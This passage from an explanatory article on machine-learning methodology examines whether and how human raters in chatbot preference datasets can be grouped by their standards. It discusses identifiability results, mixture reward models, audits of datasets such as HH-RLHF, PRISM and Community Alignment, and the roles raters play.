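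They prove that this works with high probability if each rater scores on the order of 1/(*βα*³*ε*⁴) items and the manager scores on the order of log(1/(*αβε*))/(*βε*²). Here *α* is the share of raters who are reliable, *β* is the share of top items the manager wants to find, and *ε* is the loss in average quality she will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither requirement grows with the number of raters. If *α* is 0.25 and both *β* and *ε* are 0.1, the formulas give 6.4 million items per rater and about 6,000 for the manager, before multiplying by unspecified constants. The researchers say the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary. The theorem shows that a solution is possible in principle, but these numbers are impractical for a rating project.

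"Reliable" here also means only that a rater ranks items roughly as the manager does and makes independent errors. If she values accuracy, her ratings will select the A raters, and the method will treat B1 and B2 as unreliable even though they are honest. Trusted ratings can therefore identify the group that shares the manager's standard, but they can't show that the other groups are colluding.

### Differences of degree

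Raters can differ in what they reward without forming groups. Suppose everyone values both accuracy and friendliness, and the weight they put on accuracy follows a single bell curve. These raters disagree consistently, so the simulation with one shared standard would not explain their scores. K-means with two clusters would still divide them at the middle of the curve. If raters' positions on the curve estimated from one half of the items correlate at 0.9 with their positions estimated from the other half, about 86% of raters will fall on the same side both times. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings will be about 0.51, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence of two fairly stable groups.

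A better comparison for this case uses simulated raters whose standards vary but follow a distribution with only one peak. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (Helgeson and Bair, 2016) describes a test of whether the real data cluster more tightly than simulated single-peaked data, without assuming a bell curve. If the real groups are no tighter, the researcher has no good evidence of separate types.

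A single peak wouldn't prove that there are no groups. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped distributions of the same width form a single peak if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. More raters may help, but the number of items also limits what anyone can learn. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) notes that responses to a finite number of items don't uniquely determine how a trait is distributed in a population. A model with a few distinct types of rater and a model with a smooth range of raters can therefore fit the same responses.

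Community Notes already uses a model without groups. Goyal and colleagues extend it to

rating = *μ* + *α*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*β*ⱼ + *γ*ᵢ*δ*ⱼ + error,

where *μ* is the average rating level, *α*ᵢ is rater *i*'s general generosity and *β*ⱼ is the quality of note *j*. The number *ρ*ᵢ measures how closely the rater's scores follow quality, while *γ*ᵢ and *δ*ⱼ place the rater and the note on an ideological scale. Reversing the signs of all the *γ* and *δ* values leaves the predictions unchanged, and the researchers warn against treating positive and negative values as named political camps. They tested the model on 45 million ratings and found that *ρ*ᵢ was stable when they split the data in half. So raters can have lasting, measurable differences that need no groups to describe them.

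Groups can still be a useful summary. *A multidimensional latent class Rasch model* (2012) notes that replacing a continuous trait with a few classes can make a model simpler. But adding classes doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to the real structure. In simulations in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026), fitting three classes to data generated from two did little to help recover it and could introduce false differences between classes.

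If raters differ only by degree, the borders between groups are arbitrary. A cut at 50% puts a rater who gives accuracy 51% of the weight in the same group as one who gives it 95%, and in a different group from one who gives it 49%. Reporting each rater's estimated weight alongside her group would show that the raters at 49% and 51% have almost the same standard.

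## What must a preference dataset record before its raters can be grouped?

To group raters by their judgements, a researcher has to know which judgements came from the same person. In many preference datasets, each entry records two answers and which one the rater preferred, but no rater ID.

Suppose a chatbot writes a formal and an informal version of each answer, and raters choose between them. In one population, half the raters always choose the formal version and half always choose the informal one. In another, no one has a preference, so everyone chooses at random. If each person makes one anonymous choice, both populations choose the formal version 50% of the time, and collecting more such choices won't tell them apart. The table shows what happens if each person makes two choices and the dataset records that the same person made both.

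| One person's two choices | Split population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, formal | 50% | 25% |
| Formal, informal | 0% | 25% |
| Informal, formal | 0% | 25% |
| Informal, informal | 50% | 25% |

Ten raters would nearly always be enough to tell these populations apart, because ten indifferent raters would all give matching pairs only about one time in a thousand.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, extend this example to any comparison. They score a choice as +1 or −1 and define three quantities. The average choice is *μ*. The variance between raters in their own average choices is *τ*, which measures persistent disagreement. The third, *α*, is the share of responses in which the rater has no real preference but the form makes her pick an answer. Anonymous forced choices reveal only *μ*. They fit any values of the other two that satisfy

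*α* ≤ 1 − |*μ*| and *τ* ≤ 1 − *α* − *μ*².

If 70% of choices are for the formal answer, *μ* is 0.4. Even if every rater has a real preference, *τ* could be anything from 0, where each rater chooses the formal answer 70% of the time, to 0.84, where 70% of raters always choose it and the rest never do.

If the same people judge the same pair twice, the researcher can calculate *τ* by subtracting *μ*² from the average product of each person's two choices. Equivalently, *τ* is twice the difference between the rate at which two different people disagree and the rate at which one person disagrees with herself. In the split population, those rates are 50% and 0%, so *τ* is 1. In the indifferent population, both are 50%, so *τ* is 0.

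Repeated choices still can't distinguish a rater who has no preference from one who wavers between two answers she cares about. The form needs a "no preference" option to tell them apart. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer deciding whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the chatbot or ask raters for more information. Only data with both repeats and a "no preference" option reliably led to the right decision. They built the simulation to match their theory, so it doesn't show how well this would work with people.

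The calculation assumes that a rater's two choices are independent, which is particularly doubtful for people because they may remember their first choice and repeat it. If raters with no preference did this, they would look like a population split into two groups with opposite preferences. A second pair of answers on another topic would avoid this problem and also show whether a rater's preference for formality carries over to new material.

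### Two judgements from one person

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali and colleagues prove a related result about how strongly raters' preferences vary. It concerns *M-estimators*, which include most practical learning methods. An M-estimator chooses the value *V* that minimises a sum with one term for each judgement:

Σᵢ *ρ*(judgement *i*; *V*).

The mean is an M-estimator because it minimises the sum of squared distances from the data. Standard reward model training is also M-estimation, because it minimises a sum of penalties that are larger for choices to which the model assigned a lower probability.

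An M-estimator cannot recover the variance, across raters, of the difference in value between two answers if each term in the sum it optimises contains only one anonymous judgement. With enough data, that sum depends on the raters only through the overall share who choose each answer. Suppose half the raters value the formal answer 3 points above the informal one on the Bradley–Terry scale, and half value it 3 points below. The first half choose the formal answer 95% of the time and the second half 5%, so the overall share is 50% and the variance is 9. If every rater were indifferent, the share would also be 50%, but the variance would be 0. The M-estimator must give the same estimate for both populations, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

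Two judgements per person are enough to estimate this variance. Let *J*₁ be the probability that one person chooses the formal answer twice, and *J*₂ the probability that she chooses the formal answer and then the informal one. The variance between raters in their probability of choosing the formal answer is

*J*₁ − (*J*₁ + *J*₂)².

This is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the split population and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the indifferent one. Dividing it by the square of the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the average difference converts it into a variance in value. This approximation treats the curve as a straight line, so it works best when preferences are mild. For raters 0.5 points either side of indifference, it gives 0.24, close to the true variance of 0.25. For the raters 3 points either side, it gives 3.3 instead of 9.

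The two judgements can be about different pairs of answers. The researchers train a model on linked judgements about different pairs, then use it to predict what would happen if one person judged the same pair twice. A developer could therefore use this method on a dataset with no repeated questions, if the model generalises well.

However, knowing the variance doesn't reveal the groups. Suppose half of raters choose the formal answer 75% of the time and the other half choose it 25% of the time. In another population, one rater in eight always chooses the formal answer, one in eight always chooses the informal one, and the rest choose either with equal probability. If each rater makes only two or three choices, the results have exactly the same distribution in both populations. With four choices, 32.0% of raters in the first population and 34.4% in the second would make the same choice every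 time. A researcher would need about 1,600 raters for that gap to be twice its standard error. Judgements about a variety of items can be more informative, but the example shows that linking two judgements to each rater is only the minimum.

### Why might three answers help?

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for *ternary* preferences. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises the argument, when groups have systematically different preferences, two-way choices can mix those preferences in ways that can't be separated without additional structure, so raters need to give richer feedback.

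A small example shows why comparing three answers could help. Suppose the chatbot also writes a neutral version of each answer.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the raters rank | formal, neutral, informal | neutral, formal, informal |
| The other half rank | informal, neutral, formal | informal, formal, neutral |
| Any two-way choice | 50% each | 50% each |
| Favourite of the three | formal 50%, informal 50% | neutral 50%, informal 50% |

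The populations look identical if each person compares only one pair of answers, whichever pair it is, but they look different if each person picks a favourite from all three. A rater who picks a favourite in effect makes two comparisons, because she puts that answer above each of the others, and the dataset automatically links the two. A rater who ranks all three answers makes three linked comparisons.

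Even with three-way judgements, a dataset needs rater IDs so that a researcher can link each rater's judgements on different items and identify criteria that raters apply across many of them. Without IDs, the judgements can show how many people favour each ranking of three answers, but not whether those who want formal travel advice also want formal medical advice.

Chidambaram and colleagues also developed a training method that estimates the types of rater and trains a model for each. Shirali and colleagues point out that this method is complex and is not guaranteed to succeed, and that identifying the types requires further assumptions.

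### Two coffee drinkers without names

One experiment recovered two raters' preferences from anonymous choices between two options. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two coffee drinkers, one who liked it iced and one who liked it hot. For each comparison, the computer picked one of them at random, offered two coffees at random temperatures, and recorded the choice but not who made it.

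A model that assumed a single rater learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of the two raters liked. A model with two raters, each following the Bradley–Terry formula with her own fixed preferences, recovered both sets of preferences.

The Bradley–Terry formula restricts how choices about different pairs fit together. Suppose three-quarters of people prefer colder coffee, and choose iced over lukewarm and lukewarm over hot 90% of the time each. The other quarter have the opposite preferences. Overall, people choose iced over lukewarm 70% of the time, and lukewarm over hot equally often. If they all shared one set of Bradley–Terry preferences, the odds would multiply, and they would choose iced over hot 84% of the time. In this mixed population, they choose it only 74% of the time. A researcher who is sure that each person follows the formula can infer from the gap that there is more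 than one kind of person.

The impossibility proofs don't make that assumption. Without it, the same 70%, 70% and 74% could come from identical people whose choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and anonymous data can't rule this out. So the experiment and the proofs are compatible. Dumoulin and colleagues used assumptions to make up for what the dataset lacked, and those assumptions were true because they had generated the data to fit them. Shirali and colleagues also accept that extra assumptions might make it possible to identify types of rater from anonymous data.

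Even the right formula can't always separate the two kinds of coffee drinker. If they were equally common and had exactly opposite preferences, every choice would be 50–50, as if everyone were indifferent. The simulated drinkers were easier to separate because the iced-coffee drinker had a much narrower range of preferred temperatures and made only 40% of the choices.

Dumoulin and colleagues had to specify in their model that there were two raters. The approach failed when they also tried it on a language model, with one simulated rater who preferred short sentences and another who preferred long ones. They call discovering rater groups in such data a difficult and open problem.

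### What does MiCRo recover?

The two-rater coffee model is a *mixture of Bradley–Terry models*. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, applied a more flexible version to chatbot answers. For a prompt *x* and answers *a* and *b*, their model is

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*x*) *σ*(*r*ₖ(*x*, *a*) − *r*ₖ(*x*, *b*)).

Each component *k* is a reward model that gives an answer the score *r*ₖ, and *σ* is the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The weight *w*ₖ(*x*) measures how much component *k* matters for prompt *x*, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers choose the number of components. Training then uses the recorded choices, without rater IDs, to fit the scores and weights together, with a penalty that discourages any one component from dominating.

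In their main tests, Shen and colleagues derived the training choices from ratings of individual attributes rather than directly from people's comparisons of answers. They used two datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, that contain ratings of answers on several attributes, such as correctness and length. For each attribute, they marked the higher-rated answer as preferred. They then pooled these choices and left out pairs on which all the attributes agreed. If one answer was more correct and the other was longer, the pool could contain two opposite choices about the same pair, with no record of which attribute had produced each.

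The table shows how often some components agreed with the ratings on four of RPR's nine attributes. A figure below 50% means the component usually favoured the answer that was worse on that attribute.

| Model | Clarity | Factual accuracy | Creativity | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 47% | 42% | 68% | 88% |
| Component 4 | 100% | 96% | 33% | 35% |
| Component 8 | 28% | 31% | 90% | 95% |
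| Component 9 | 92% | 87% | 46% | 94% |

The mixture separated conflicting standards that the single model had blended, but its ten components didn't each match a separate standard. Six favoured creative and funny answers over clear and accurate ones, three did the reverse, and component 9 combined clarity and accuracy with humour. Adding components beyond a certain number barely changed the accuracy of the best ones, so accuracy gives little guidance on how many standards there are.

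Using the best component for each attribute gave an average accuracy of 92.1% on RPR, compared with 65.9% for the single model. This overstates the mixture's advantage, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best of ten components. In a fairer test, they trained the weights on 50 examples per attribute, each with a written description of what the user wanted. The mixture then reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for a mixture with fixed weights.

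When trained on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary comparisons that includes HH-RLHF, and tested on RPR, the mixture scored 81.1% and the single model 80.0%. This gain is much smaller, and closer to what a developer with existing preference data could expect.

Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an error it can't remove when the population contains different groups. Their proof applies to any prediction that uses only the prompt and the two answers, so a mixture model without information about who is choosing has the same limit. In the split population at the start of this section, it would also have to predict 50% for every choice. It can do better only if other information, such as a description of what the user wants, indicates which component to use.

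The components, which the paper calls "subpopulations", need not be groups of people. In the main tests they came from attributes, and one set of raters with identical standards could have supplied all the ratings. With ordinary comparisons, one person who wants accuracy in medical advice and wit in a birthday poem would contribute to two components. The model can represent both preferences because its weights depend on the prompt.

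To find groups of people, the model would have to treat each rater's choices as a set. MiCRo gives a series of choices the probability

∏ⱼ Σₖ *w*ₖ(*x*ⱼ) Pₖ(choice *j*),

which allows a different component for every choice. The earlier mixture model of raters instead uses

Σₖ *π*ₖ ∏ⱼ Pₖ(choice *j*),

which keeps each rater in one group throughout, with *π*ₖ as that group's share of raters. In the split population, the first formula gives two formal choices in a row a probability of 25%, and the second gives 50%. Only the second matches what one person does, and a researcher can't use it without knowing which choices are hers.

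### What four datasets release

Public preference datasets differ greatly in how much of this information they keep. The table compares Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, PRISM, and Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset with raters in five countries.

| Dataset | Rater IDs | Raters per item | Judgements per rater | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | No | One | Not recoverable | Separate helpfulness and harmfulness tasks, with the terms left mostly to raters |
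| HelpSteer3-Preference | No | Several | Not recoverable | Guidelines for judging overall helpfulness |
| Community Alignment | Yes | Ten or more for some prompts | About 60 on average | Choose the preferred answer |
| PRISM | Yes | Usually one | Dozens | Score answers by personal preference |

HH-RLHF provides the least information for grouping raters. Researchers can't tell whether two comparisons came from the same person, so they can't look for groups of raters within either the helpfulness or the harmlessness task.

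HelpSteer3-Preference keeps several individual scores for each item, but without rater IDs these scores can't distinguish the split population from the indifferent one. If three randomly chosen people compare a formal and an informal answer, all three agree 25% of the time in either population. More raters per item give a better estimate of the overall share who prefer each answer, but they don't show whether the same people take the same side next time. The dataset also includes the raters' written reasons, but clustering these would group judgements rather than people.

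PRISM's IDs link each person's scores. Each person scores up to four answers to their opening message, so even one conversation contains several linked comparisons. But people wrote their own messages, so two raters have almost never scored the same answers. Researchers therefore can't correlate raters' scores directly. They have to compare them using a model of the text, and separate what people reward from what they chose to talk about.

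Community Alignment comes closest to providing both rater IDs and overlap, with more than 2,500 prompts that at least ten people judged. Even so, most pairs of raters would share no prompt. Ten raters form 45 pairs, so 2,500 prompts with ten raters each would produce about 112,500 pairings, but the dataset has more than 3,000 raters, who form about 4.5 million pairs. A mixture model that uses all of a rater's judgements would therefore be a better choice than clustering by pairwise agreement, which would leave out most of the data. In DICES, everyone judged the same conversations, so raters overlap much more, but the dataset is far smaller.

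A new dataset can include rater IDs without revealing who the raters are. A random number for each person is enough, as long as it stays the same across all of that person's judgements.

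## What have audits of preference datasets found, and what follows from a finding?

A researcher can audit a preference dataset to find which properties raters favor overall, or to find groups of raters who favor different properties. If half the raters prefer formal answers and half prefer informal ones, an audit of the pooled labels will find no preference, while an audit by rater group could find both preferences. The five audits and audit tools below work mainly on pooled labels, and none of them clusters raters.

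### Thirty-two differences between answers

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *measurable preferences*, the ways in which the two answers in a pair differ, from *expressed preferences*, the differences that help predict which answer raters chose. If both answers in every pair are formal, we can't tell from the labels whether raters like formality.

To find the differences, the researchers convert each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one answer's list from the other's. People can't interpret the individual numbers, so the researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the resulting list from only a few active features. Theirs has 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair. This restriction encourages each feature to represent one recurring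 difference, such as emojis in one answer but not the other.

GPT-5 then reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. To check the description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate with its values, and about 20 of the 32 features usually pass. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the choices:

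P(raters choose *a* over *b*) = *σ*(*α* + *βz* + *γℓ*).

Here *z* is the feature's value for the pair, *ℓ* is the difference in length and *σ* is the Bradley–Terry curve. The length term stops a feature from getting credit just because it tends to appear in longer answers.

They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The datasets were HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset), votes from LMArena (a website where visitors compare chatbots), upvotes on Reddit comments, and the data mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models.

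For five of the datasets, the researchers report how well the features predicted the choices, measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The features averaged 0.672, while a reward model trained on the full text averaged 0.766. On average, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but this ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. A readable list of features for HH-RLHF therefore leaves out most of the predictable signal. Much of the loss occurs before the autoencoder, since even the full lists of numbers it takes as input captured only about half of the reward model's improvement on that dataset.

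Some Community Alignment raters had written down why they chose an answer. The method never used these explanations, so they provide a separate check. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

### Votes against refusals

The table shows how some of the features change an answer's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points, when length is held constant.

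| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

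Movva and colleagues compared the five datasets in the table directly by using a language model to check 10,000 pairs from each for the same properties. Some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena, while in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any property in the comparison.

These reversals are a reason to check datasets before mixing them, but they don't show that the raters had different standards, because the questions and answers differed too. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious topics such as abortion, where a joke might annoy someone who enjoys jokes elsewhere. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the questions and answers, researchers would need people from both projects to judge the same answers.

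The criterion behind Community Alignment's sustainability result could easily be misnamed "dislikes environmentalism", but "dislikes irrelevant advice" seems more accurate. Most of the raters (75%) described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and when the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had little to do with the question. Questions about the environment, where such advice would be relevant, would help test the name.

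The researchers also read the LMArena pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature. Typically, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other produced unsafe content, and the voter chose the unsafe one. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%; guessing would score 25%. Results on the other parts of the benchmark hardly changed.

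This is strong evidence that the feature identified labels that made the reward model less safe, but weaker evidence about what LMArena's voters as a whole want. Voters write their own prompts, so the people who see a chatbot refuse a toxic request are mostly the people who made one. Other voters might have preferred the refusal.

### Raters who prefer paragraphs

Movva and colleagues also looked at how individual raters differ in Community Alignment, which has rater IDs. For each feature, they assumed the raters' weights follow a bell curve with mean *β* and standard deviation *τ*. A large *τ* means raters differ a lot in how they respond to that feature.

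Raters disagreed most about whether paragraphs were better than lists. They generally preferred lists (the mean weight was −0.37), but the weight varied widely between raters, with a *τ* of 0.42, almost twice the next largest value of 0.22. The researchers estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs.

The study measured how much raters differ, not whether they cluster, so that estimate doesn't show that raters who favor paragraphs form a separate group. A bell curve with this mean and spread puts about 19% of raters above zero, with no gap between them and everyone else. But two clearly separate groups would give the same mean and spread if 18% of raters had a weight of 0.53 and the other 82% had a weight of −0.57.

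As a check, the researchers split the raters in half and estimated *τ* separately in each half. Features that divided one half also tended to divide the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.77. This supports the list of divisive features, but it doesn't show that an individual rater keeps the same preference from one conversation to the next.

Another test suggests that some raters do have a lasting preference about format. The researchers used up to 16 of a rater's conversations to estimate her personal weight for paragraphs, then predicted her choices in her other conversations. This improved the AUC by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from adjusting a single feature.

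The preference for paragraphs also varied with age, education and gender, and the response to sustainability varied with country and politics. As with other demographic comparisons, these differences don't show that the people in each group share a standard.

### Records that contradict their neighbours

An audit can also look for individual labels that seem wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a team. In a dataset, each record counts as a player, and calculating the values exactly would mean retraining a model on every possible subset of records, which is impossible for the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF's training set.

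Instead, the researchers measure how one record affects a language model's prediction for another. For each comparison *i*, they find the 15 comparisons with the most similar prompts. They show the model one of these neighbours, *j*, as an example and calculate

Δ(*i*, *j*) = ln P(recorded choice *i* | example *j*) − ln P(recorded choice *i*).

If the model gives the recorded choice a 60% chance without an example and a 20% chance with one, Δ is −1.10. The researchers average Δ over the 15 neighbours and compare the result with the neighbours' own averages. An unusually low value means that similar examples make the recorded choice less plausible. An unusually high value tends to mean that the choice looked very implausible without an example, so almost any example makes it more plausible.

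They flagged the 8,500 most extreme records, about 5% of the training set, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Gemini classified 41% of the pairs as contradictory. It labelled the flagged record as faulty, alone or together with its neighbour, in 32.4% of cases, more than twice the 14.9% rate for records chosen at random.

However, the researchers found only a small share of such records. If the random sample was typical, Gemini would find fault with about 24,000 records across the training set, and they flagged only 2,750 of these. The result also depends on Gemini's judgement, because nobody collected new human labels. On the separate test set, the researchers compared Gemini with two other language models, and all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of pairs. Gemini confirmed 191 errors there, but at least two models agreed on only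 118, and all three on 38.

Even an arbiter that always identified the better answer couldn't tell a careless rater from one with a different criterion. If most neighbouring comparisons come from raters who judge by accuracy, the honest choice of a rater who judges by friendliness will seem to contradict them. This is more likely in HH-RLHF because it combines two tasks. In some of the confirmed errors, a rater preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. A rater in the helpfulness task might have chosen it because her instructions asked for the more helpful answer.

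Song and colleagues found that a model trained on the full dataset ranked the preferred answer higher in 71% of clean records but only 41% of confirmed contradictions. The contradictions therefore go against the main pattern in the data, but so would choices based on a consistent minority criterion. When they reversed or deleted the faulty records and retrained the model, its accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96%, with one full training run per version. HH-RLHF has no rater IDs, so no one can check whether the repairs removed random mistakes or mostly overruled a few raters who agreed with one another.

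### Criteria that win half the time

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) turns a preference dataset into a rubric that a language model can use to score answers. For each of 1,000 comparisons, a model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the two answers differ. The method clusters similar criteria (rather than raters), rewrites each cluster as one criterion and selects about 20 for the rubric.

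The researchers tested rubrics from several methods on four datasets, including HH-RLHF. They checked whether the criteria were clear, whether different models gave similar scores when using them, whether they helped predict human choices, and whether an answer could score well while violating a criterion's purpose. No method did best on every test. One repair step reduced the share of deceptive answers that scored high from 46.4% to 36.0%.

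Another step raised accuracy in predicting human choices from 65.0% to 68.6% by selecting criteria on which the preferred answer usually scores higher. That makes sense for building a single rubric, but it could discard a criterion that divides two groups of raters. If half the raters want long answers and half want short ones, longer answers win about half the time, so this step would drop length even though it decides every choice.

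The same problem affects *Feedback Forensics*, an online tool that measures how closely a dataset's labels follow a stated objective, such as "prefer the more formal answer". A language model following the objective tries to reproduce the original choices, and the tool calculates

strength = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5) × relevance,

where relevance is the share of comparisons to which the objective applies. If it applies to every comparison and raters split evenly between formal and informal answers, accuracy is 50% and the strength is 0. For each group separately, the strength would be 1 and −1. The tool lets users select raters or group the data by a column when they load a single dataset, so a researcher could use it to compare groups that she had already found.

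Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, hand-labelled the human values in 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, then trained a classifier to label the rest of that dataset and two others. Seeking information was the most common value in the hand-labelled sample, at 37%, while justice and rights accounted for 3%. But for HH-RLHF the researchers analysed chosen and rejected answers together, so their percentages describe which values the conversations contain, not which ones raters reward.

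### How would an audit by rater group work?

The table sets out a possible sequence, with the evidence for each step on preference data.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Check rater IDs, judgements per rater and overlap | Works where developers release IDs |
| 2. List the ways in which paired answers differ | Works for many features, across seven datasets |
| 3. Test whether raters differ consistently across items | Works for one formatting preference |
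| 4. Plant simulated rater groups and try to recover them | Mixed results |
| 5. Group the real raters and rule out false groups | No convincing demonstration |
| 6. Name each group's criterion | Works for some pooled preferences, untested for recovered groups |
| 7. Test the names on new items with the same raters | Not part of any of these audits |

Step 2 comes before clustering because the choice of answers limits which criteria anyone can recover. Raters in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. But PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and Movva and colleagues found that these answers differed mainly in style, tone and how willing the model was to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content. The same raters could therefore appear to form different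 groups in the two datasets.

A rater's estimated weights are also noisier when the rater has made fewer judgements. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of an estimated weight is roughly 2/√*n* after *n* judgements. At 60 judgements, about the average in Community Alignment, the standard error is 0.26. Given the published values of *τ*, real differences between raters would account for about 73% of the variation in the estimated weights for paragraphs, but only 42% for the next most divisive feature. Clustering on all the features would therefore add a lot of noise to the one clear difference between raters.

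In step 4, the simulated raters should judge the same number of items as the real raters, with the same gaps. If the method can't find two planted groups under those conditions, its failure to find groups among the real raters is weak evidence that there are none. Kim and Kim's tests showed that a method that works on an easy dataset can fail on a harder one.

Step 5 has to include checking whether chance, differences of degree or the topics that raters chose could explain the groups. In the closest attempt on preference data, Sorensen and colleagues grouped PRISM's raters. Using two groups appeared to help, but the gain disappeared with eight.

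For step 7, a researcher could format one answer from Community Alignment both as paragraphs and as a list, then show the two versions to raters with opposite estimated preferences. If the wording is identical, a difference in their choices must come from the format. In the original data, answers written as paragraphs may also have been more personal or less practical. Oesterling and colleagues tested their names similarly, by editing responses, but the raters in that test were language models labelling safety.

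### What are the raters there to do?

Suppose an audit passes all these tests and finds that 60% of raters reward accuracy and 40% reward friendliness. The right response depends on why the developer asked for the raters' judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can *extend* the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They can provide *evidence* about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have *authority* to decide how the chatbot should behave, because they represent the public.

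Applied to the split between accuracy and friendliness, these roles suggest different responses:

| Role of the raters | What the split suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | Some raters aren't applying the developer's standard | Retrain them, or replace those who keep diverging |
| Give evidence about a fact | Some raters are judging something else | Rewrite the question and choose raters who know the subject |
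| Give evidence about a community's preferences | The community may be divided | Keep the groups apart and estimate how common each is |
| Decide on the public's behalf | The public's representatives disagree | Use a fair decision rule with a representative panel |

A simple misreading of the question needs correcting whatever the raters' role. Some DICES raters, for example, judged the whole conversation when the question was about the chatbot's reply.

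The reversed LMArena labels are a harder case. The developer can overrule voters if their role is to extend its own judgement. But if their votes are evidence of what visitors prefer, reversing them falsifies that evidence, and it would be better to keep the votes and enforce safety separately. The voters don't have authority in Coyne's sense either, because they chose to visit the site and don't represent the public. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's rankings with the labels reversed, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 rating points. The new ranking may be a better guide to safe behaviour, but it no longer reflects how people voted.

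Developers don't always make the raters' role clear. OpenAI's researchers wrote that the raters for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, were aligning it to the researchers' own preferences. The researchers favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. This selection suits the extension role, but it could also exclude people with minority criteria before any data are collected. An audit of the remaining raters might then find only one group, even if the public is divided.

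Unclear instructions could also create groups. Coyne points out that raters told to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Different raters might choose differently. A developer could test this by stating the role explicitly and asking the same raters to judge similar items again. If the groups disappear, the developer has no reason to build a reward model for each.

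Coyne recommends choosing a role for raters by asking what would make a judgement correct. A question about a medication dose has a factual answer, so raters should be knowledgeable and provide evidence. Whether a word is offensive depends on the community's standards. The chatbot's tone is largely the developer's choice, while its approach to political controversies calls for public input. Coyne therefore recommends separate rating processes for different qualities, each with its own instructions and raters.

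For accuracy and friendliness, this would mean asking raters which answer is more accurate and, separately, which is friendlier. Raters would no longer have to decide privately how to balance the two, but the developer would still have to choose a balance. Raters could also still disagree on the separate questions, as the Safe RLHF figures showed.

### One reward model or several?

If the groups are real and both standards are legitimate, the developer could train a reward model for each. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for going further and adapting to individuals. She argues that pooling serves minorities badly, and that a person in the minority on tone, detail and format will be badly served on all three. As evidence that adaptation helps, she cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised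 language models. This evidence supports adapting to users, but it doesn't test adapting to groups recovered from raters.

She considers several objections to personal models. A shared model is easier to audit, and people can expect the same treatment from it. Personal models cost more and need personal data, which could reveal sensitive traits or help a system manipulate its user. Preferences may also be too unstable to learn, and a chatbot that always caters to them could trap people in a filter bubble.

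Gârbacea replies that personalisation can be limited. A chatbot could adapt its tone, length and level of detail while keeping the same rules on factual accuracy and safety for everyone. This answers much of the objection about shared standards, but less of the objection about manipulation, since a system can use tone and emphasis to persuade. She also claims that personalisation can help minorities without making the majority worse off. That is plausible with plenty of data, but splitting a small dataset could make every group's model worse.

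A simple case shows when splitting helps. Suppose two equally large groups provide *n* judgements in total, and their weights on formality differ by *d*. The squared standard error is about 4/*n* for a pooled estimate and 8/*n* for each group's own estimate, because each group has half the data. The pooled estimate also misses each group's true weight by *d*/2. Separate estimates are therefore more accurate on average when

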